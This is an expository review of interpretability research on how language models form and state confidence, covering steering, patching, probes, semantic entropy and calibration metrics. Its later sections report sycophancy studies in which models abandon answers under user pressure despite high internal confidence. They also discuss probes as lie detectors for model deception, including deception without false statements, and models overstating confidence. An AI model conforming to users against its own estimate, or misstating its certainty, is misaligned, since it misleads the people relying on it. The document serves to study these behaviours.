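Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma a trivia question and its earlier answer, followed by a line break. They then asked it to rate the answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended the prompt with "Confidence:". Gemma had answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

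A token's activations can depend only on the text up to that token. At the line break, the model has processed the question and the answer but no mention of a rating. If Gemma works out its confidence only when asked, changing the activations at the line break should barely affect the rating.

**Steering.** The researchers built a steering vector from the difference in average activations between 25 answers that Gemma had rated very high and 25 that it had rated very low. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector can't simply represent whether an answer is correct. Adding the vector at the line break raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, with the largest effect in layers 21–25 of the model's 62. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break. At the final colon, where the model outputs the rating, it worked best in layers 30–35.

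Next, in a patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original layer 25 activations at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. A full recovery was unlikely because the damaged answer still affected all the other tokens. Ablation at the line break also partly disrupted the ratings.

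The line break might store the answer itself instead of an assessment of it. To check, the researchers moved its activations from one question to another. When a highly rated answer received the activations of a low-rated one, its rating fell, and when a low-rated answer received those of a highly rated one, its rating rose. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar ratings. The activations therefore carry something that sets the rating, but it could be cruder than a judgement of the answer. For example, it might be how obscure the topic is, since obscure topics tend to go with low confidence.

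**Attention blocking.** *Attention* lets each token in a model draw on information from earlier tokens. Kumaran and colleagues selectively cut these connections in Gemma, using a short prompt with a scale from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control token. Blocking the colon from drawing on the question and answer had no more effect than the control. The researchers conclude that Gemma retrieves a stored assessment rather than making a new one when asked.

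The results were less clear with the original, longer prompt. Cutting the colon off from the line break made no difference, probably because the roughly 100 tokens of instructions between them also carried the information. Hiding the answer from all later tokens changed about 70% of ratings. When only the line break could draw on the answer, 40% still changed. Much of the information therefore reaches the rating by other routes, and the model may do some of the assessment while processing the instructions.

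The researchers found the same pattern on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with a 0-to-100 scale, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping worked at the line break, but ablation had no effect. Its written reasoning already contained much of the same information.

#### More than token probabilities

Six summaries of Gemma's token probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained only 10% of the variation in its confidence ratings. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues also intervened on the activations at the last token before the answer, which determine the answer's first token, and the ratings didn't change. Both results support the self-evaluation view that the stated number comes from a separate assessment rather than a readout of token probabilities.

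However, the extra information did not make the ratings more accurate. Gemma's average token probability separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 for its stated confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, later found that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will stand by its answer than of whether the answer is right.

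In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected when a model was working from corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence did not reveal the problem. For the models and task it covers, the paper describes stated confidence as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible.

### Accuracy and stated confidence in separate directions

Miao and Ungar examined activations from an earlier point, before the model answered. They had models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. One probe predicted this share from activations at the end of a prompt that asked only for an answer. Another predicted stated confidence, using a prompt that asked the model to say, without solving the problem, how likely it was to solve it. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes' R² on new questions reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85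 for stated confidence.

They then compared the two sets of weights using the *cosine*, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This is Miao and Ungar's main evidence for the readout view.

#### Why a cosine of zero is weak evidence

Suppose a model has two features, x₁ for how famous a person is and x₂ for how many facts it has stored about that person. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The accuracy probe uses only x₁, so its weights are (1, 0). The confidence probe uses only x₂, so its weights are (0, 1). Then

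cosine = (1 × 0 + 0 × 1) / (1 × 1) = 0

But the probes' predictions are x₁ and x₂, which have a correlation of 0.9. From the accuracy probe's prediction for a question, you could make a very good guess at the confidence probe's.

For any two linear probes with weights w and v, the correlation between their predictions is

correlation = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the activations. The cosine is the same formula without Σ, so it ignores the fact that some activations rise and fall together. Small cosines are also normal in large models. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 activations per token in each layer, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584 = 0.017, positive or negative.

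Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection and ran further tests, though some of these would also miss the relationship in the example. They measured angles between larger sets of directions, but these angles, like the cosine, don't account for correlations between activations. They also removed ten accuracy directions from the activations and found that the confidence probe kept 96–99% of its R². In the example, removing x₁ would not change x₂, so the confidence probe would keep all of its R² despite the correlation of 0.9.

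Two of their results are more informative. They searched for the combinations of accuracy directions and confidence directions whose values were most strongly correlated, and the highest correlation in any layer was 0.40, compared with 0.9 in the example. They also found that the accuracy directions alone explained at most 5.6% of the variation in stated confidence. If stated confidence in the example were equal to x₂, the figure would be 0.9² = 81%. These correlations suggest that the link between the two kinds of information is weak in these models, and the cosine adds little to that evidence.

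#### Solving and rating together

Miao and Ungar also computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and computed an accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 in layer 21 when the prompt asked only for confidence, but fell as low as −0.63, in layer 15, when the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem. They call this *reasoning contamination* and suggest that working on a problem interferes with judging one's chances of solving it.

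The experiment doesn't fully support the name. Under the joint prompt, the model had to give its rating first, and the researchers read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The difference must therefore come from the instructions to solve the problem. The two extreme values also come from different layers. The cosine depends heavily on how researchers find the directions, since subtraction gave +0.26 where the probes gave less than 0.04.

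#### The two-stage correction

To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar gave the model each question with 11 versions of the confidence prompt. Most versions told it how confident to be, and one told it to assume that it was probably wrong. The vector is the average difference between activations that led to stated confidence above 75% and those that led to stated confidence below 25% on the same question. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 45% without steering, and the vector could lower this to 18% or raise it to 86%. A vector made from mathematics problems also worked on trivia.

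Comparing versions of the same question removes differences in difficulty, but the versions still have different instructions. The vector may therefore control how closely the model follows instructions about confidence, not the model's own assessment. If so, it would be useful for studying performed confidence, since the model may use the same direction when it plays a cautious character.

The correction first uses the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. The researchers then steer the model by the amount that, on average, brings its stated confidence to that estimate. The table shows the effect on mathematics problems.

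| Model | ECE before (points) | ECE after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

These figures compare average stated confidence with average accuracy over 50 attempts, so they can't be compared with scores based on single answers. Miao and Ungar don't report how well calibrated the probe's estimate itself was.

They steered only along the direction for stated confidence. Steering along the accuracy direction would test the readout view more directly, because if that view is right, the stated number should barely change.

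### The parts that raise the number

Zhao and colleagues looked for the components inside a model that raise its stated confidence. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered factual questions, then rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the conversation with the true answer, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed. Their main analysis used cases where this preference fell sharply, which meant the model was much surer of its own mistake than of the truth. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference.

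Removing 3,000 connections from each model, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same for all three sets of questions.

Replacing the model's answer with a different, plausible wrong answer had nearly the same effect as replacing it with the correct one. On Zhao and colleagues' scale, the preference for high numbers fell by 7.7 points with the wrong answer and 8.5 with the correct one, and the same ten components ranked highest in both tests. They take this as evidence that the components raise confidence in any answer the model has given.

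This result is less surprising given how Zhao and colleagues designed the analysis. They selected cases in which the model behaved like a person who sincerely believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and who is therefore less sure of both Canberra and Melbourne. When they also analysed cases where the true answer raised the model's confidence, they found a set of components that included none of the original ten. Models can therefore sometimes recognise the true answer when shown it, through components that the main analysis left out.

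The result fits both views. On the readout view, the components add confidence that the model's information doesn't support. On the self-evaluation view, the model has assessed its answer incorrectly. Only about three of the leading ten components overlap with those that recall the answer, but this doesn't favor either view, because a separate assessment of the answer would also use partly different components.

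#### Does the correction improve discrimination?

Zhao and colleagues reduced overconfidence by steering the ten leading components in the opposite direction. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure facts, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111. Lowering every score will reduce the ECE of a very overconfident model, so ECE can fall like this even if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

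They don't report AUROC, but their Brier scores can be compared with those of a constant guess. If a model gets 20% of its answers right and states 20% every time, its Brier score is

0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

More generally, always stating the accuracy p as the confidence gives a Brier score of p(1 − p). The table uses the steering strength with the best Brier score. The accuracy figures are estimates, calculated by subtracting the original ECE from the average stated confidence. They are exact if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

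| Model and questions | Estimated accuracy | Brier score before | Brier score after | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 17% | 0.430 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| Qwen, search-engine questions | 21% | 0.485 | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Qwen, multiple-choice general knowledge | 62.5% | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.234 |
| Llama, PopQA | 20% | 0.495 | 0.146 | 0.160 |

Steering does slightly better than the constant guess in three cases and worse in the fourth. For Qwen on PopQA, it improves the Brier score by 0.300, but replacing every rating with "17%" would have improved it by 0.289, so nearly all of the gain comes from lowering the ratings. The small remaining advantage shows that the steered ratings contain some information about which answers are right, but the original ratings may already have contained it.

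Choosing the setting with the lowest ECE can even remove the advantage. When Zhao and colleagues ablated the ten components in Llama, its ECE on PopQA fell to 0.018, the lowest they achieved there, but its Brier score was 0.161, no better than the constant guess. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* uses a formula that explains how this can happen:

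Brier score = calibration term − resolution + p(1 − p)

*Resolution* measures how much accuracy varies with stated confidence. If the calibration term is close to zero and the Brier score is close to p(1 − p), resolution must also be close to zero. Llama had become well calibrated by giving ratings that barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tried *Platt scaling*, an ordinary recalibration method that fits a curve from past ratings to the share of answers that were right. It reduced ECE more than these interventions did in all four comparisons. For Qwen on the search-engine questions, for instance, ECE was 0.016 with Platt scaling and 0.103 with the intervention. The intervention is therefore more useful for showing which components affect the stated number than for correcting it.

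### How far the results conflict

The researchers all write about "confidence", but they measured different things at different moments.

| | Kumaran and colleagues | Miao and Ungar | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 3 27B | Base models with 7–8 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters |
| Point examined | Just after the answer, and where the rating comes out | Before any answer | Where the rating comes out |
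| Contrast used to find confidence | Answers that the model rated high or low | Prompts that led to high or low confidence | The model's wrong answer and the true one |

Most of the results could be true of a single model. It could assess its answer and store the result, as Kumaran and colleagues found, and later components could then raise the stated number. The components Zhao and colleagues identified fit this order, since they act mostly in middle and late layers, at the token where the model outputs its rating. Before the model answers, Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe estimates how hard the question is for it. A model could make little use of that information beforehand and still assess its answer afterwards.

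The studies disagree about how closely a model's stated confidence is related to its accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues call the stored assessment a sophisticated self-evaluation, and Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 suggests it tracks correctness moderately well. Miao and Ungar found almost no connection between stated confidence and accuracy in their smaller models. This could be due to size or to training, since base models have had little training in rating their own answers. Nobody has yet run both analyses on the same model at the same token.

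Researchers also disagree about how much information a model has before it answers. Miao and Ungar's probe of one layer of Qwen2.5-7B gave predictions that correlated at 0.80 with the model's accuracy over 50 attempts. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations at the last token before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, though they explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence. Part of the difference may arise because a success rate over many attempts is easier to predict than the outcome of one.

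The choice of rating scale may also matter in small models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared formats in Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters and found a correlation of only 0.126 between ratings from 0 to 100 and ratings in words. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), however, tested reasoning models including the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and found that steering vectors made with a scale from 0 to 9, a scale from 1 to 100, and the words "low", "medium" and "high" all worked about equally well on competition mathematics. Larger models may thus have a common internal signal behind different scales, although a vector that raises or lowers the average rating needn't rank individual answers consistently.

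### Internal signals under social pressure

None of these three studies shows that an audience causes the gap between stated confidence and internal information. The models overstated their confidence when they had no particular audience, so the gap could come from training or from a fixed habit. Kumaran and colleagues note that they didn't test instructions to respond "uncertainly" or "confidently". Such instructions might change the stored assessment or only the step that turns it into a rating.

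Their method could separate these possibilities. If a description of the user comes after the line break, it can't affect the activations there, so any change in the rating must arise later. If the description comes before the question, researchers can take the line-break activations from a neutral conversation and patch them into one with an admiring user. If the rating then falls back towards its neutral level, the admiring user had changed the stored assessment. If it stays high, that is weaker evidence that the assessment was unchanged, because patching at this token restored only a quarter of the lost confidence in the original experiment.

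Published studies of social pressure have used internal signals in other ways. The closest test is by Zhang and colleagues, who studied the effect of critical and approving remarks. They compared stated confidence with token probabilities and did not look at activations. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) did examine activations. After a user suggested a wrong answer, it probed the model at the end of each sentence of its reasoning. The probes predicted the probability of the correct answer relative to the user's answer, with an R² of 0.48 in the smallest model and 0.74 in a model with 8 billion parameters. The user's influence is therefore detectable before the model replies. But the probes predict which answer the model will give, so they can't distinguish a model that has come to believe the user from one that will agree without believing them.

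*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) has a similar limitation. It trains probes to detect when a model is giving in to a user, then steers the model along the directions the probes find. This can locate the parts of a model that produce sycophantic answers, but the probes' training labels describe what the model said, not how sure it was.

*Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models resisted pressure more when their internal confidence margin, a measure of certainty that runs up to 1, was higher. But under aggressive pressure to conform, Qwen2.5 still gave way more than 60% of the time when its margin was close to 1. A model that abandons an answer despite a high margin may be conforming without having changed its estimate, or it may have been less certain than the margin suggested.

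## Which internal measure, if any, counts as the model's credence

A model may give way even though its confidence margin is high. Whether it is then saying something it doesn't believe depends on whether the margin measures its credence. Every test that compares a model's statements with an internal measure has this problem. Researchers usually choose internal measures for how well they predict errors, but a good predictor of errors needn't be a good measure of belief. A teacher who knows that a pupil always confuses Slovakia with Slovenia can predict these mistakes, even though the pupil has no doubts.

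### Token probabilities

An answer can have a low probability just because the model could have worded it differently, as Lin and colleagues pointed out. Length also lowers the probability, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. A sentence of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a total probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Researchers often average over the tokens instead, which gives 0.95 in this example, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that this correction has little theoretical justification.

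*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that small models often answer multiple-choice questions with a few tokens that each have a probability above 0.999, even when the answer is wrong. In its example, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters chose D with no measurable uncertainty about the token, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Samples drawn from those same token probabilities would almost certainly all have been D, so the two measurements presumably used different settings. Whether this model looks certain or close to guessing seems to depend on those settings.

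Training after pretraining also changes token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that training on human feedback made them less well calibrated, and they also depend on how a model is taught to reason. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models built from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base. The one trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, had lower token-level confidence than the other but used more decisive language. The training may have changed how sure the model was, or only how predictable its wording was, and token probabilities can't show which.

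### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues deal with the problem of wording by grouping sampled answers by meaning. They sample ten answers to a question and put two in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. The *semantic entropy* of question x is then

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) × log₂ P(c | x)

Here c is a meaning, and P(c | x) is the total probability of all the answers that express it. If token probabilities aren't available, the share of sampled answers that express c serves as an estimate of P(c | x).

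One of their questions asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model may sometimes name a different mutant, G12D. Suppose ten samples, all worded differently, fall into three meanings:

| Meaning | Samples | Share | Share × log₂(1 / share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| A different protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

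The semantic entropy is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 = 1.29 bits, or 1.30 if the terms are not rounded first. Entropy over the exact wordings would be log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and it would stay there even if all ten answers meant G12C, whereas semantic entropy would fall to zero. Semantic entropy measures the spread across all the answers to a question, so the 60% share for G12C is more useful for checking a model's stated 90% confidence in that answer.

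Semantic entropy, which groups a model's answers by meaning, separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy calculated over wordings instead of meanings scored 0.691, and a probe trained on correctness scored 0.687. But grouping errors can make a model look uncertain. On a question about when a television service launched, the method counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings.

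#### The same wrong answer every time

If all ten samples had been G12D, the semantic entropy would be zero, as it would be for ten right answers. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors and doesn't cover those a model makes consistently, for example because it learned a common misconception.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on four models' answers to science and trivia questions. It called an error *self-consistent* if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 when the wrong answers varied between samples, but only 0.36–0.54 when they were self-consistent. The low scores follow from the definition. Self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, while some right answers have a little, so semantic entropy can rank the errors as more reliable.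 More importantly, larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that reasoning also makes errors more consistent. It cites a test on graduate-level science questions in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that for 28% of such questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who ran the test, although a few may have had the wrong answer marked as correct.

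A measure of credence should detect uncertainty, so sampling agreement can miss a model's errors and still measure its credence. A model that has absorbed a misconception may be sure of it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions and got an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77–0.92 for probes. It concludes that semantic entropy detects uncertainty, not incorrectness.

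Samples can also agree for reasons unrelated to the question, which is a more serious problem. When researchers shuffled the answer options in the multiple-choice tests, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29% in one case, because the model had partly been choosing by position. Agreement on "C" therefore overstates how settled the model is on the content of option C, and anyone using this measure should shuffle the options between samples. Even when a model consistently chooses the same content, it may hold that answer weakly. Guo and colleagues found that a Qwen model dropped almost half of its unanimous diagnoses when asked to consider another diagnosis.

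### Probes

Tan and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent errors when trained and tested on the same kind of questions, and 0.69–0.79 when tested on the other kind. This might suggest that the models have doubts that never appear in their sampled answers.

Another of their experiments makes this less convincing. They gave answers written by Qwen2.5-7B to other models and trained probes on those models' activations. The table shows how well each probe detected Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions.

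| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote the answers | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.813 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.874 |

Probes on a smaller Llama model's activations detected Qwen's errors almost as well as probes on Qwen's own activations, and probes on a larger Llama model's activations detected them better. Since a Llama model can't contain Qwen's doubts, a probe can evidently succeed by picking up signs that an answer is wrong, whether or not the model that wrote it treats them as reasons for doubt. Different models also tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer.

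#### Levinstein and Herrmann's objections

Before proposing the four standards for belief, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann criticised probes as lie detectors. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they rebuilt two well-known kinds of probe on a model with about 30 billion parameters.

The probes that did well on simple facts but failed on negated ones were trained on sentences labelled true or false. At first they were 37–41% accurate on negated scientific facts, worse than guessing. After Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data, accuracy rose only to 53–60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlates with truth in simple sentences.

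Even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what an uncle says, because the uncle is always wrong. The forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he uses his own predictions when he buys shares. Similarly, a probe is trained to give accurate probabilities, regardless of how the model uses the information.

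The other kind of probe needs no labels. *Contrast-consistent search* gives a probe the activations for a sentence and its negation, and trains the two outputs, p₊ and p₋, to minimise

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every claim, but it also rules out moderate confidence. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty even if the model's credence is 60%. At best, such a probe can show which claims a model accepts.

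Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes trained to give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. The probes reached a low loss but were only 50–57% accurate, mostly because they had learned to detect which sentences contained a negation. Better data might prevent this, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that coherence of this kind still couldn't single out truth. A probe that tracked whether a claim is "true and commonly believed" would pass the same test, because the probability that it is and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

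Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, adds that models can deceive without saying anything false, and a probe for falsehood may miss such deception. The equivalent for confidence would be a model that gives a correct answer without mentioning a serious doubt.

#### How far the replies succeed

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that training probes on more varied sentences would probably improve them. But more data can't rule out every property a probe might track instead of truth, because the claims that researchers can label also tend to be widely accepted and easy to check.

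Intervening on the model answers the uncle example better. Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper describes an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones. They then shifted the activations along that direction and checked whether the model still judged the sentences correctly. If its judgements change as predicted, the model was using that information, and such use was missing in the uncle's case. So far these tests mostly show that a model uses a distinction between true and false. To count as a credence, the internal state would also have to come in degrees, and small changes to it would have to shift the model's choices gradually.

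Researchers can also train a probe to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether its sampled answers agree, instead of whether its answers are correct. This prevents the probe from learning to detect mistakes that don't show up in that behaviour, but the probe also inherits the behaviour's faults. If the sampled answers agree because the model prefers option C, the probe will give a high confidence score.

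Levinstein and Herrmann's objections are to the methods for measuring models' beliefs, and don't show that models lack beliefs. They argue that tracking what is true could help a model predict text, so whether models have beliefs is an empirical question.

### What a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy

Whether probes measure the model's own view or its record on similar questions is something researchers can test. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They added a small set of trainable weights to each model and a linear probe on its final activations. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the right option, and output consistency as

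consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 1 − 0.242 / 2 = 0.88. If the favoured option is right, its accuracy is 97%, and if it is wrong, its accuracy is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88 either way. Confident errors therefore show which of the two a trained model has learned to predict.

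The models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy before training, and the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 after training. Part of the gain may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence.

After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its accuracy predictions on new medical subjects correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of a random guess, although its accuracy was close to zero on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. In arithmetic, predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The new arithmetic problems closely resembled the training problems, while the new medical questions came from separate fields such as ophthalmology.

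Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every set of questions to check whether this similarity was the reason. The table shows the correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with consistency, so a negative number means the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 |
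| Science or medicine | All subjects | −0.13 |

The same trend appeared for individual questions, with predictions closer to consistency the less a question resembled the training data. Models learned to predict consistency early in training and accuracy later. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still predicted consistency but mostly lost the ability to predict accuracy.

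Yax and colleagues compare a model's prediction of its own consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model draws on how concentrated its answers are. They compare its prediction of its own accuracy to third-person knowledge, which an outside observer could gain by watching the model succeed and fail, as a teacher does with a pupil.

A correctness probe may not show that a model's stated confidence is insincere. On questions like those in its training, the probe may reflect the model's past accuracy on similar questions, which the model doesn't use when it answers. If the model says "95%" and the probe gives 40%, the model may be sincerely overconfident. On unfamiliar questions, the probe mainly reflects how concentrated the model's answers are. That concentration is a better candidate for the model's credence, but sampling would measure much the same thing without training a probe.

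The results also suggest a limit on training models to report their confidence. A model trained this way might state well-calibrated confidence on familiar subjects but, on other subjects, state high confidence in the errors it makes consistently. This is an inference, because Yax and colleagues trained a probe rather than the models' own reports, and the weights they added left the models unable to answer the questions. They also tested only fairly small models that answered without reasoning.

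### Three measures on the same questions

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares stated confidence, probes and agreement among sampled answers. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance and tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of 500 factual and mathematical questions. They sampled ten answers per question and trained the probes to predict whether those answers would disagree.

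Researchers asked for stated confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. If the formats measured the same thing, they should have ranked the questions similarly, but none of the correlations came near the required 0.60. They ranged from −0.069, between numbers and the choice to answer, to 0.247, between labels and the choice to answer.

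About 87% of the stated confidence numbers were 90 or higher. Under the scoring rule, answering is worthwhile if the chance p of being right is above two-thirds, since p − 2(1 − p) is then positive. Yet the models declined to answer 26.8% of the questions where they had stated at least 90%. The researchers tested only stated confidence this way. Their results show that it doesn't stay consistent when the format changes, but they don't show that probes or sampling agreement would.

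The researchers had all three measures for 842 questions, so they could compare how well each predicted right answers after adjusting it to past results. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that reflects how well a measure separates right answers from wrong ones, and higher is better.

| Measure | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
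| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error because its adjusted values stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%. Sampling agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence and the best Brier score. The researchers had trained the probe to predict sampling agreement, so the probe's good result isn't independent support for that measure.

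How the measures disagreed depended heavily on the analysis. Using 50% as the line between high and low confidence, the researchers found 86 questions with low stated confidence and high agreement, which they called excessive hedging, and only 9 with high stated confidence and low agreement, which they called performative certainty. These counts make the models look too modest, although they had given numbers of 90 or more to most questions. This happened because the adjusted labels almost never exceeded 50%, so hardly any question could count as performative certainty. Without the dividing line, the average difference between stated confidence and agreement was −0.006, and no feature of the questions reliably predicted the difference.

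Pooling questions can also mislead. Across all test questions, the correlation between raw stated confidence and the probe was 0.086. It rose to 0.83 after the researchers adjusted both measures separately for each model and question set, mostly because some sets were harder than others. A study could report either figure as the agreement between what models say and what they represent internally.

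### Hedging words and the faithfulness score

People often express confidence with phrases such as "probably" or "I think". To check such words against an internal measure, researchers use a *faithfulness score*:

F = 1 − |D − C|

D is how decisive the words sound, from 0 to 1, and C is the model's internal confidence on the same scale. A score of 1 means D and C match. Gani and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate decisiveness, and its ratings of short texts correlated at 0.88 with people's ratings.

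The score inherits every doubt about C. Suppose two models give the same answer, each with a token probability of 0.95 and a sampling agreement of 0.60:

| What the model writes | Decisiveness | F with token probability | F with sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is definitely X" | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| "It is probably X" | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

With token probability, the blunt model is the more faithful one, and with sampling agreement, the cautious model is. Gani and colleagues found a reversal like this when they scored the written reasoning of two models on five sets of questions of varying difficulty. These are average faithfulness scores, weighted evenly across the range of internal confidence:

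| Internal measure | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Token probabilities weighted using activations | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.660 | 0.674 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B looks more faithful on two measures and slightly less faithful on the third. The correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence across reasoning steps also varied, from 0.45 with token probabilities to 0.16 with sampling agreement.

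The scale of an internal measure can also affect whether a model seems to sound too sure or not sure enough. Gani and colleagues' token measure has no natural maximum, so they divided it by 8 and capped it at 1. On this scale, DeepSeek-R1-8B had an average internal confidence of 0.77 and an average decisiveness of 0.72, so it sounded a little less sure than it was. Dividing by 10 would have lowered its internal confidence to about 0.61, and the same words would have sounded too sure.

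The study also compared ordinary models with versions trained on long written reasoning, and one finding holds for both of its measures of internal confidence. On graduate-level questions, this training reduced the decisiveness of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.80 to 0.46. Its internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79 by token probabilities and from 0.84 to 0.89 by the activation-weighted measure. The model had picked up the hesitant, self-questioning style of written reasoning without becoming less sure on either measure. Prompts that asked models to express their uncertainty faithfully didn't raise the scores.

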